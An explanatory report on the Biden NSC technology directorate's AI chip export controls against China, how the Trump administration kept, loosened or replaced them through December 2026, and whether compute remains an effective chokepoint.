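# The Biden NSC Technology and National Security Directorate: its track record and what outlasted it

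## What was the directorate, and what did it set out to do?

The Technology and National Security Directorate was an office on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy across departments. President Joe Biden's team created it in 2021 to coordinate policy on technology competition with China. It is known mainly for the export controls of October 7, 2022, which cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence and from much of the equipment for making them. The administration tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024. The directorate's staff also worked on Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25).

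The directorate's officials based the controls on a belief that more compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, makes better AI. They also believed that so few companies supply the necessary chips that the United States and its allies could decide who gets them. They acted on this a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI was still a minor subject in Washington.

### What NSC staff can and cannot do

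NSC staff work for the president and have no regulatory power. They can call departments to a meeting, draft presidential orders and memoranda, take disputes to the Principals Committee (the NSC's cabinet-level meeting) and keep pressing agencies that are slow to act. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, issues export controls, grants or refuses licenses and pursues violators.

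Credit for the chip controls is hard to assign. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security lists them among its accomplishments in a fact sheet on its Biden years, but former White House officials say that they led and Commerce often held back. The fullest version of the White House account is a Carnegie Endowment study (2026) by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials and concede that some may have described their own roles too favorably. Better evidence comes from a former official at Commerce, the rival agency, who told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that Tarun Chhabra, the directorate's head, "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in."

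Chhabra's full title was special assistant to the president and senior director for technology and national security, according to his official biography, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tarun Chhabra*. He had trained as a lawyer, served on President Obama's NSC staff and then joined the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019. Several colleagues followed the same path into government, though not all of them to his office:

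- Jason Matheny, CSET's director, became deputy assistant to the president. He split his time between the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and his brief covered domestic as well as foreign technology policy.
- Chris McGuire was a career civil servant and no CSET scholar. He had directed research for the National Security Commission on AI, a body that reported to Congress. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast, he says he began at the science office, then spent almost three years at the NSC and rose to deputy senior director.
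- Saif Khan, CSET's specialist on the chip supply chain, helped to design the controls.
- Ben Buchanan, another CSET scholar, belonged to the small group that pushed for the controls in 2021 and 2022. He later moved to the White House chief of staff's office, where, as CSIS (2024) introduced him at a public event, he was leading many of the administration's AI initiatives.

### The idea they brought with them

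Most of the theory behind the directorate was in print before any of its officials took office. Buchanan (2020), in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, reduced machine learning to three ingredients: computing power, algorithms and data. That same year he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington worried too much about data and too little about computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he recalls that he was convinced by the "scaling laws", a 2020 finding that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. The researchers who made that finding later founded the AI company Anthropic.

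Compute is also the only one of the three ingredients made in a factory. Researchers publish algorithms, and data is easy to copy, but a leading-edge chip plant costs more than $10 billion and cannot run without highly specialized machines. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) reported that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held over 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment, while China produced about 2 percent. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. A supply chain stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because their governments can cut off a customer. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries stopped selling to China, its share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 percent to 0.2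 percent.

Chhabra supported the same idea in *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a five-author CSET report that included "Exploit hardware chokepoints" among its ten proposals for working with allies.

In McGuire's account of the finished argument, AI improves with compute, perhaps exponentially, so chips will matter more each year. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using equipment from five firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Since nobody can make an advanced chip without some American technology, American law can apply to every advanced chip, wherever it is made. The team wanted to act quickly because it thought that, if progress was exponential, a small early restriction would have large effects later.

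The 2020 papers differ from the eventual policy on one large point. By 2022 the directorate wanted to deny China both chips and the tools to make them. Khan and Flynn wanted to deny China the tools but keep selling it chips, except to the military and the surveillance apparatus. They reasoned that China would have less cause to build its own chips if it could buy good ones. *Agile Alliances* likewise aimed to keep China dependent on imported AI chips.

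### Why they wanted it, and how far ahead was far enough

Officials supported the policy for different reasons. The Pentagon worried that the Chinese military was catching up, and China's military modernization became the public justification. McGuire's reasons were more specific to AI. He argued that whoever had the better models would have the edge in cyber operations, military logistics and battlefield decisions. Biden officials also spoke to the Carnegie Endowment about a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Buchanan denies that the case for the controls depended on such a race. He told ChinaTalk that the same chips help to model nuclear weapons and break codes, uses the government also cited when it justified the rules.

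They also differed in how sure they were that the scaling laws would hold. According to McGuire, some colleagues were certain, while he considered it only a strong possibility. He thought the controls would be worthwhile either way, but if scaling had stalled, the United States would still have lost sales, used up goodwill with allies and given China a reason to build its own chip industry, in exchange for a much smaller advantage.

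In a speech on September 16, 2022, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of China in chips, as it had previously tried to do. "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible," he said. Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, think this phrase describes Biden's technology policy better than the official slogan of a "small yard, high fence", which promised tight controls on a few items. The technical reason for the change was that a buyer can make up for having older chips by using more of them. In raw arithmetic speed, about three of Nvidia's A100 chips equal one of its successor, the H100. China could therefore make up for a fixed lag of two generations with more money and electricity, which the directorate expected it to find.

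The White House took a long time to act on this. The Principals Committee approved the directorate's strategy paper in the summer of 2021, and a first plan for the controls existed by the end of that year. The NSC, Pentagon, State Department and Energy Department favored them. Treasury objected most loudly, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward its view. Treasury officials expected China to catch up regardless and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, since a cutoff would push Beijing to build its own. Khan and Flynn had made a similar argument for selling chips, but they had combined it with a ban on chipmaking tools.

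Biden sided with the NSC. Two events influenced the timing. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made a tough measure easier to adopt. That month the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed licenses to sell the A100 and H100 to China. The full rules came out on October 7.

### How the controls worked

A license requirement means that a company may export an item only with government permission, which can be routine or nearly impossible to get. The October 2022 rules came with a presumption of denial, so they worked much like a ban on the advanced chips they covered. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how the rules also blocked the software and machinery for designing and making those chips, and the components that China would need to build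 such machinery itself.

The chip controls applied abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The first Trump administration had used the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Biden team applied it to all of China for certain types of chip. In late 2021, with the China plan under way, Sullivan asked why the government would not do the same to Russia. It did so when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before it applied the rule to China as a whole.

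For chips, BIS needed a line that an exporter could check against a data sheet. It chose a measure of speed now called total processing performance (TPP). In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter, less precise numbers. The October 2022 threshold was 4,800. The fastest version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, performs about 148 trillion, so it scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the threshold.

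In 2022, however, the rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS reasoned that training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow links would make the cluster ineffective. Nvidia promptly made versions of its chips with slower links. The A800 ran at 400 gigabytes per second but was otherwise almost the same as the A100, and the H800 was a similarly slowed H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the silicon in both as basically identical to the originals. China could legally keep buying nearly the best AI chips in the world for another year.

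In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The TPP limit stayed at 4,800 for data-center chips of any density, but very dense ones were now restricted from 1,600. CSIS describes the change more simply, as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. A less strict tier began at 2,400 for chips of middling density, and the H20, at 2,368, was just below that. The new rule covered the A800 and H800, as well as the overseas facilities of companies with headquarters in China. Raimondo's department had proposed letting Nvidia sell something "basically equivalent" to the A800, one person told The Wire China, but the White House and the other agencies refused. Buchanan says he would use the density measure from the start if he could do it again.

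The December 2024 package addressed gaps in the earlier rounds. BIS barred the sale to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor fast enough to keep up with it, from the HBM2E generation onward. It also extended controls to equipment that American toolmakers built in foreign plants, using a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking machinery. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of firms that need a license to receive American goods. The package also dealt with a bridge at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The bridge, an overhead track for moving wafers, joined an advanced plant to an older one, so equipment that the older plant could legally buy was in effect serving both. The package still allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China.

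### Japan and the Netherlands

U.S. controls on chipmaking equipment made little sense if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept selling to China. The United States negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for months without success, then imposed its own controls in October 2022. Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, called this "a down payment" to show the allies that the United States would bear costs too. In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, and by the end of the month both governments had agreed to restrict their own exports.

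The three governments did reach an understanding, but it was loose. They kept disagreeing about which machines and Chinese customers to cover, and whether their engineers could still service equipment already in China. American rules were stricter on all three points. Buchanan says the alternative was to impose the foreign direct product rule on the allies' equipment from the beginning, as the United States had done with chips. BIS adopted such a rule in December 2024, but even then it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

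### Which policies were the directorate's own

The table sorts policies by who pushed for them and who ran the process, since by signature alone the directorate wrote nothing.

| Policy | Formal author | The directorate's part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 controls | BIS | Originated. It wrote the strategy and, with the NSC's economics staff, identified the chokepoints and the legal tools |
| October 2023 and December 2024 controls | BIS | Originated the approach, then coordinated the agencies that revised the limits |
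| January 2023 understanding | Three governments | Coordinated. Sullivan led the talks, and Raimondo took a larger role later |
| NSM-25 | The president | Coordinated. The 2023 AI executive order had called for it |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | BIS | Coordinated. The aim of keeping large chip clusters in trusted hands came from the NSC's strategy, and officials elsewhere, including the Pentagon, worked on the text |
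| Limits on US investment in Chinese technology | The president and Treasury | Contributed |
| AI executive order, October 2023 | The president | Contributed |
| CHIPS and Science Act, August 2022 | Congress | Contributed |

The CHIPS Act, which put about $52 billion into American chip manufacturing, is the hardest of these to place. Buchanan takes no credit for it and says Chhabra and Khan deserve "tremendous credit". The Carnegie Endowment study gives the leading role to Raimondo, and traces the law to a 2021 science bill by Senators Chuck Schumer and Todd Young and to a defense act that had already authorized the chip subsidies. All three officials may have worked hard on the law, but given its origins in Congress, it would probably have existed without the directorate. It also served a different purpose, since Buchanan himself calls it a supply-chain policy, which a person could support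 without expecting much from AI.

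## Which of its policies survived under Trump, and which were reversed?

President Trump kept most of the Biden controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and in November 2026 his administration limited chip rentals, which Biden's team had never done. He also let China apply to buy a much better chip than Biden's rules allowed, scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced the national security memorandum on AI. The table shows where each policy stood in early December 2026.

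| Policy | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on advanced chips for China | October 2022, tightened October 2023 | In force, but with easier licensing for the Nvidia H200 and weaker chips since January 2026 |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory | October 2022, tightened December 2024 | In force |
| Foundry due diligence rule | January 2025 | In force, tightened November 2026 |
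| Worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule | In force |
| Rest of the AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Unenforced from May 2025, mostly repealed November 2026 |
| NSM-25 | October 2024 | Replaced by NSPM-11 in June 2026 |
| AI executive order | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
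| Limits on US investment in Chinese technology | August 2023 order, in effect January 2025 | In force, and written into law in December 2025 |

### Who took over the office's work

Trump at first kept the NSC's senior technology post and gave it to David Feith, a State Department official from his first term. In April 2025 he dismissed Feith and several colleagues, shortly after the activist Laura Loomer brought him a list of NSC officials she considered disloyal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting national security adviser in May and put more than a hundred NSC staff on leave in one day.

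Through the rest of 2025, the people with the most influence over chip policy worked outside the NSC. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI, wanted American chips sold widely abroad, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department ran the licensing. *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), Trump's memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11), also reflects this shift. It gives the president's science adviser a part in seven tasks and the national security adviser a part in three, mostly to receive reports.

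The NSC returned to chip policy in November 2026, this time with the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule on rented chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. BIS normally drafts such rules itself and asks other agencies for comments. Chris McGuire, formerly the directorate's deputy head, called the arrangement unprecedented and said it proved that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026). McGuire is not neutral about Commerce, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said that Commerce stood in the way for months.

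As in 2022, the NSC was pushing a reluctant Commerce Department. But Treasury, which had been the most vocal opponent of the original controls, helped write their largest extension four years later.

### The controls that stayed

Trump's officials kept the basic limits on chips and chipmaking tools. In August 2025 they even withdrew the standing permissions that let the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese plants. They then gave both companies annual licenses for 2026, which kept the plants running but let Washington decide each year whether to renew approval.

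The rules were less clear for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that before then, Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without licenses. Trump officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules.

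The foundry due diligence rule, issued in the last week of Biden's term, addresses a different route to advanced chips. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know where they will end up. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made processor parts for a Chinese design company, Sophgo, that matched parts in Huawei's AI chips. In response, BIS now requires foundries to presume that any logic chip made with a 16-nanometer process or finer is a restricted AI chip for data centers, unless they can show otherwise. They can do so if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

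The November 2026 rule removed some of these ways out for designers without approved or authorized status, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company therefore gains less by ordering through a design office in, say, Singapore.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

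Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could legally rent one in another country and use it remotely. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, mostly leaves that old interpretation in place and regulates the chips rather than their rental. A supplier now needs a license to ship advanced chips to any data center abroad if it knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving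 the chips, its owner or operator needs the license. The rule still applies to chips moved into a foreign-made server.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of TPP, the speed measure in the earlier chip rules. An H100 scores 15,824. A B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. The limit in chips is therefore:

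12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so a Chinese customer reaches the limit with between four and five racks. That is little computing power for a company training leading models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same 16-bit speed as the H100. That cluster would be about 2.7 times the limit.

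The count covers a single data center or a group of "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to work as one system. A company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of several unlinked sites. It could use them to run trained models but would struggle to train one large model across the sites.

The rule's strictness will depend on licensing. BIS promises to review applications case by case, whereas the October 2022 rules came with a presumption of denial. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because BIS does not consider these systems the same kind of security threat. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable.

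The rule also requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely to pass them on. The commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not cover the data center control, so the American company still needs a license to rent more than the limit to Chinese customers.

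The rule applies only to chips outside the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

Early reports suggest a large effect in Southeast Asia. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues collected, by December 4 Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four countries there, and banks had suspended loans for some data center projects. These reactions came in the first two weeks, before companies could know how BIS would treat their applications.

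### The H20 and the H200

The largest concession to China came through licensing decisions and had little to do with the technical limits on chips. Under Biden, Nvidia needed no license to sell the H20 to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed a license requirement through a letter to the company, leaving the published thresholds unchanged. The government was concerned about the H20's fast memory and links to other chips, since a chip with modest arithmetic speed but fast memory can still be very good at running trained models. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion in inventory and orders.

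Trump reversed this within three months. In July, after its chief executive Jensen Huang had lobbied Trump, Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licenses. In August, Trump confirmed that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. The arrangement was legally awkward because the 2018 law behind the export controls bars fees for license applications. It also produced very little revenue, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

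In December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the sales revenue going to the government. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's, and every version of Biden's controls would have blocked it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the announcement into a rule in January. Sellers still need a license, but BIS now reviews each application for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. Several conditions apply:

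- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the seller must certify that American customers will not go short.
- Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.
- The Chinese buyer must show adequate security procedures and may not put the chips to military use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China.

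The testing condition also gave the government a way to collect the money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff when they do. Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.

The January rule was a major retreat from the directorate's policy, but it had little early effect on China's supply of chips, partly because of China's own choices. In late February 2026, Nvidia told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had earned nothing from them so far and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

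### The AI Diffusion Rule

Biden's last large chip rule was also the first that Trump's officials rejected outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Biden left office, required a license to send advanced chips to any country in the world. It then made exceptions, which in effect sorted countries into three tiers:

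- Eighteen close allies and partners, among them Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced limits. Each could receive roughly 50,000 H100s' worth through 2027 under ordinary licenses, on top of small orders and sales to data center operators that had passed a security review.
- China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo remained cut off.

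Large cloud companies from the United States and certain allied countries could apply for a single authorization to build around the world, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In return, they had to keep at least three quarters of their computing power in the United States and the top-tier countries. This quota reflected the NSC's aim of keeping the largest clusters in trusted hands.

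The rule also placed the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished AI model. It covered only unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without such a control, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips to train a leading model might have obtained the finished model from a data center abroad.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The rule formally remained in place for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied, since some of it restated older guidance. The November 2026 rule repealed the worldwide license requirement, most of the exceptions and the control on model weights.

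Two pieces of the Diffusion Rule remain, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception that lets companies move advanced chips between most countries in order to develop and manufacture them. The other, more important piece extends the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to shipments between any two countries. Trump's officials kept this extension, and their own rule relies on it. A server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, so without the extension a license requirement for Malaysia would miss much of the trade.

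All five countries that now face a license requirement were in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Trump's officials have therefore brought back part of the rule's approach for the countries they trust least, but without capping how many chips each may import.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Biden's national security memorandum on AI lasted about 19 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called it outdated and said it imposed "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The two memoranda compare as follows.

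| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses and rights | A companion framework listed banned uses and set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" ones | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, with a governance policy to follow within 90 days |
| Testing of frontier models | AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two models before release | Pentagon and intelligence agencies to standardize tests for national security AI |
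| Protection of AI labs from theft | Foreign operations against AI companies became a top intelligence priority, and agencies were to warn developers of threats | Partnerships with willing companies on staff vetting, mock attacks and data center security |
| Compute for government | Agencies to consider large-scale AI when planning computing facilities | A roadmap within 90 days, including high-security computing facilities and a test range |
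| Limits on vendors | No comparable rule; agencies were to make it easier for more companies to compete | No company may be able to disable or alter a system without government approval |

The largest change concerns restraints on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued alongside NSM-25, banned specific uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or remove human control from decisions to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework, and its public text has no such list. It requires agencies to obey the Constitution and privacy law and makes commanders responsible for compliance, but those duties already existed, and it is harder for an official to check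 a particular project against a general duty than against a specific ban. The new governance policy or NSPM-11's classified annex may contain more detailed limits.

The purpose of testing also changed. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The institute was to look for abilities that could endanger the public, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. NSPM-11 focuses on whether the systems that soldiers and spies use are reliable and secure. Unlike NSM-25, it is not addressed to the secretary of commerce, whose department houses the institute. Trump covered frontier models more generally in a separate executive order the same month.

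The Trump memorandum continues Biden's policy on security and computing power, and is often more specific. It names "malicious distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers, and offers companies help similar to what defense contractors receive. Its vendor rules are new. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

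### The 2023 executive order, the AI Safety Institute and investment rules

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office, ending the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which made American "dominance" in AI the goal and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for it.

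The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up under Biden, survived, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks by agreement with their developers. It now also assesses foreign models, and that fall it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models.

The limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI have a firmer legal basis than they did under Biden. They began as an executive order, which any president can revoke, and took effect less than three weeks before Biden left office. In December 2025 Congress wrote an expanded version into the annual defense act and gave Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue the new regulations.

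## Is compute still treated as a chokepoint, and has the chokepoint held?

In early December 2026 the White House and congressional leaders still treated compute as the point where the United States could hold back Chinese AI, and Congress was close to writing much of that view into law. The chokepoint has held only in part. China cannot make nearly enough advanced chips, and its developers complain of the shortage. But Chinese companies have rented chips abroad and bought smuggled ones, and their best models have stayed months rather than years behind American ones.

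### How far the idea has spread

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the November 2026 rule on rented chips was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. The bureau assumed the restrictions were worth protecting, which Treasury had disputed in 2021. Its announcement also committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology", so the administration has not entirely chosen between denying chips and selling them.

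Three bills in Congress would go further. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that senators planned to add all three to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the bills the last approval they needed. None of the three was law at that point, and negotiators had not released the final text.

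| Bill | Main provisions as of December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, targets Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Tells Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad |
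| MATCH Act | Gives allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment, and makes companies such as ASML get US permission to service restricted tools in China |

The administration already refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China, so the first bill would mainly take that decision away from the president for a year and a half. It would leave the H200 policy in place, though Congress could object to individual licenses. The MATCH Act addresses the disagreement over servicing that Biden's officials never settled with the Dutch and Japanese. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House has also passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend export controls to remote access.

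The Chip Security Act may be weaker than it sounds. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) read the version that a House committee passed in March and found that Commerce could choose among several security methods and had up to a year to require one. Periodic audits would qualify as a method, and nothing required them to be unannounced, so a smuggler might move the chips back for the day of the audit. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise.

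China's embassy in Washington condemned the bills as "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. Three months later, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft, published on October 16, exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. China has few leading chips to withhold, but its companies have had to learn to build large clusters from weaker ones, and Beijing may want to protect that knowledge.

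### The case for selling China older chips

The main alternative to denial is to sell China good chips that are a step behind the best. The argument for this is better than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it sound when he told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running code on its chips, and moving to another company's chips takes months of work. If Chinese developers can buy adequate Nvidia chips, few will switch. Huawei then has less revenue to spend on research and fewer demanding customers to find faults in its products. American companies keep the newest chips and so keep their lead. Washington can also threaten to cut off these dependent customers in a later crisis, but it can cut them off only once. A ban now uses up that threat and gives Huawei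 the whole Chinese market, which ABC News' *Nvidia faces challenges despite Huang's return* (2026) puts at $50 billion.

There is some evidence for the lock-in. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

But the argument requires that each Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip. That would be true if Huawei were short of customers, but if it is short of production capacity and sells everything it makes, an Nvidia sale only adds to China's total compute. The argument also requires Beijing to accept dependence, and Beijing has been discouraging purchases since 2025. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, Faisal reports, and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the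 previous quarter. So the policy of selling has not really been tested, partly because Beijing did not want it.

### Does capability still depend on compute?

Chinese developers think limited compute still holds them back. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American ones because it had been trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his own team used most of its supply to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less. DeepSeek's statement is hard to dismiss as a trailing lab's excuse, since it names a specific weakness and a plan to fix it with more training.

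Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a contrasting account when he published the company's internal training data on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, and reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives the example of three successive Claude Sonnet models that were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. That stage also uses compute, so the example shows a change in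 where compute is useful more than a reduced need for it.

How much hardware is 10^26 operations? If an H100 averages 40 percent of its top speed of 989 trillion operations per second in a long training run, a reasonable assumption, then:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days. A Chinese company renting just under the new limit of 758 H100s would need more than ten years to do the same run. But 32,500 chips is well within reach of a large Chinese company with its own data centers, so export controls probably cannot prevent a single run of this size. A Chinese developer would still need Anthropic's methods to get the same results from that run.

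The two accounts are consistent if compute for research is counted along with compute for the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI development, because labs use so much of it on experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, but lists compute for experiments among the sources of better algorithms. Lin was complaining about a shortage of compute for such research. A country's total number of chips therefore still matters, even if the size of its largest training run matters less than the directorate's officials expected.

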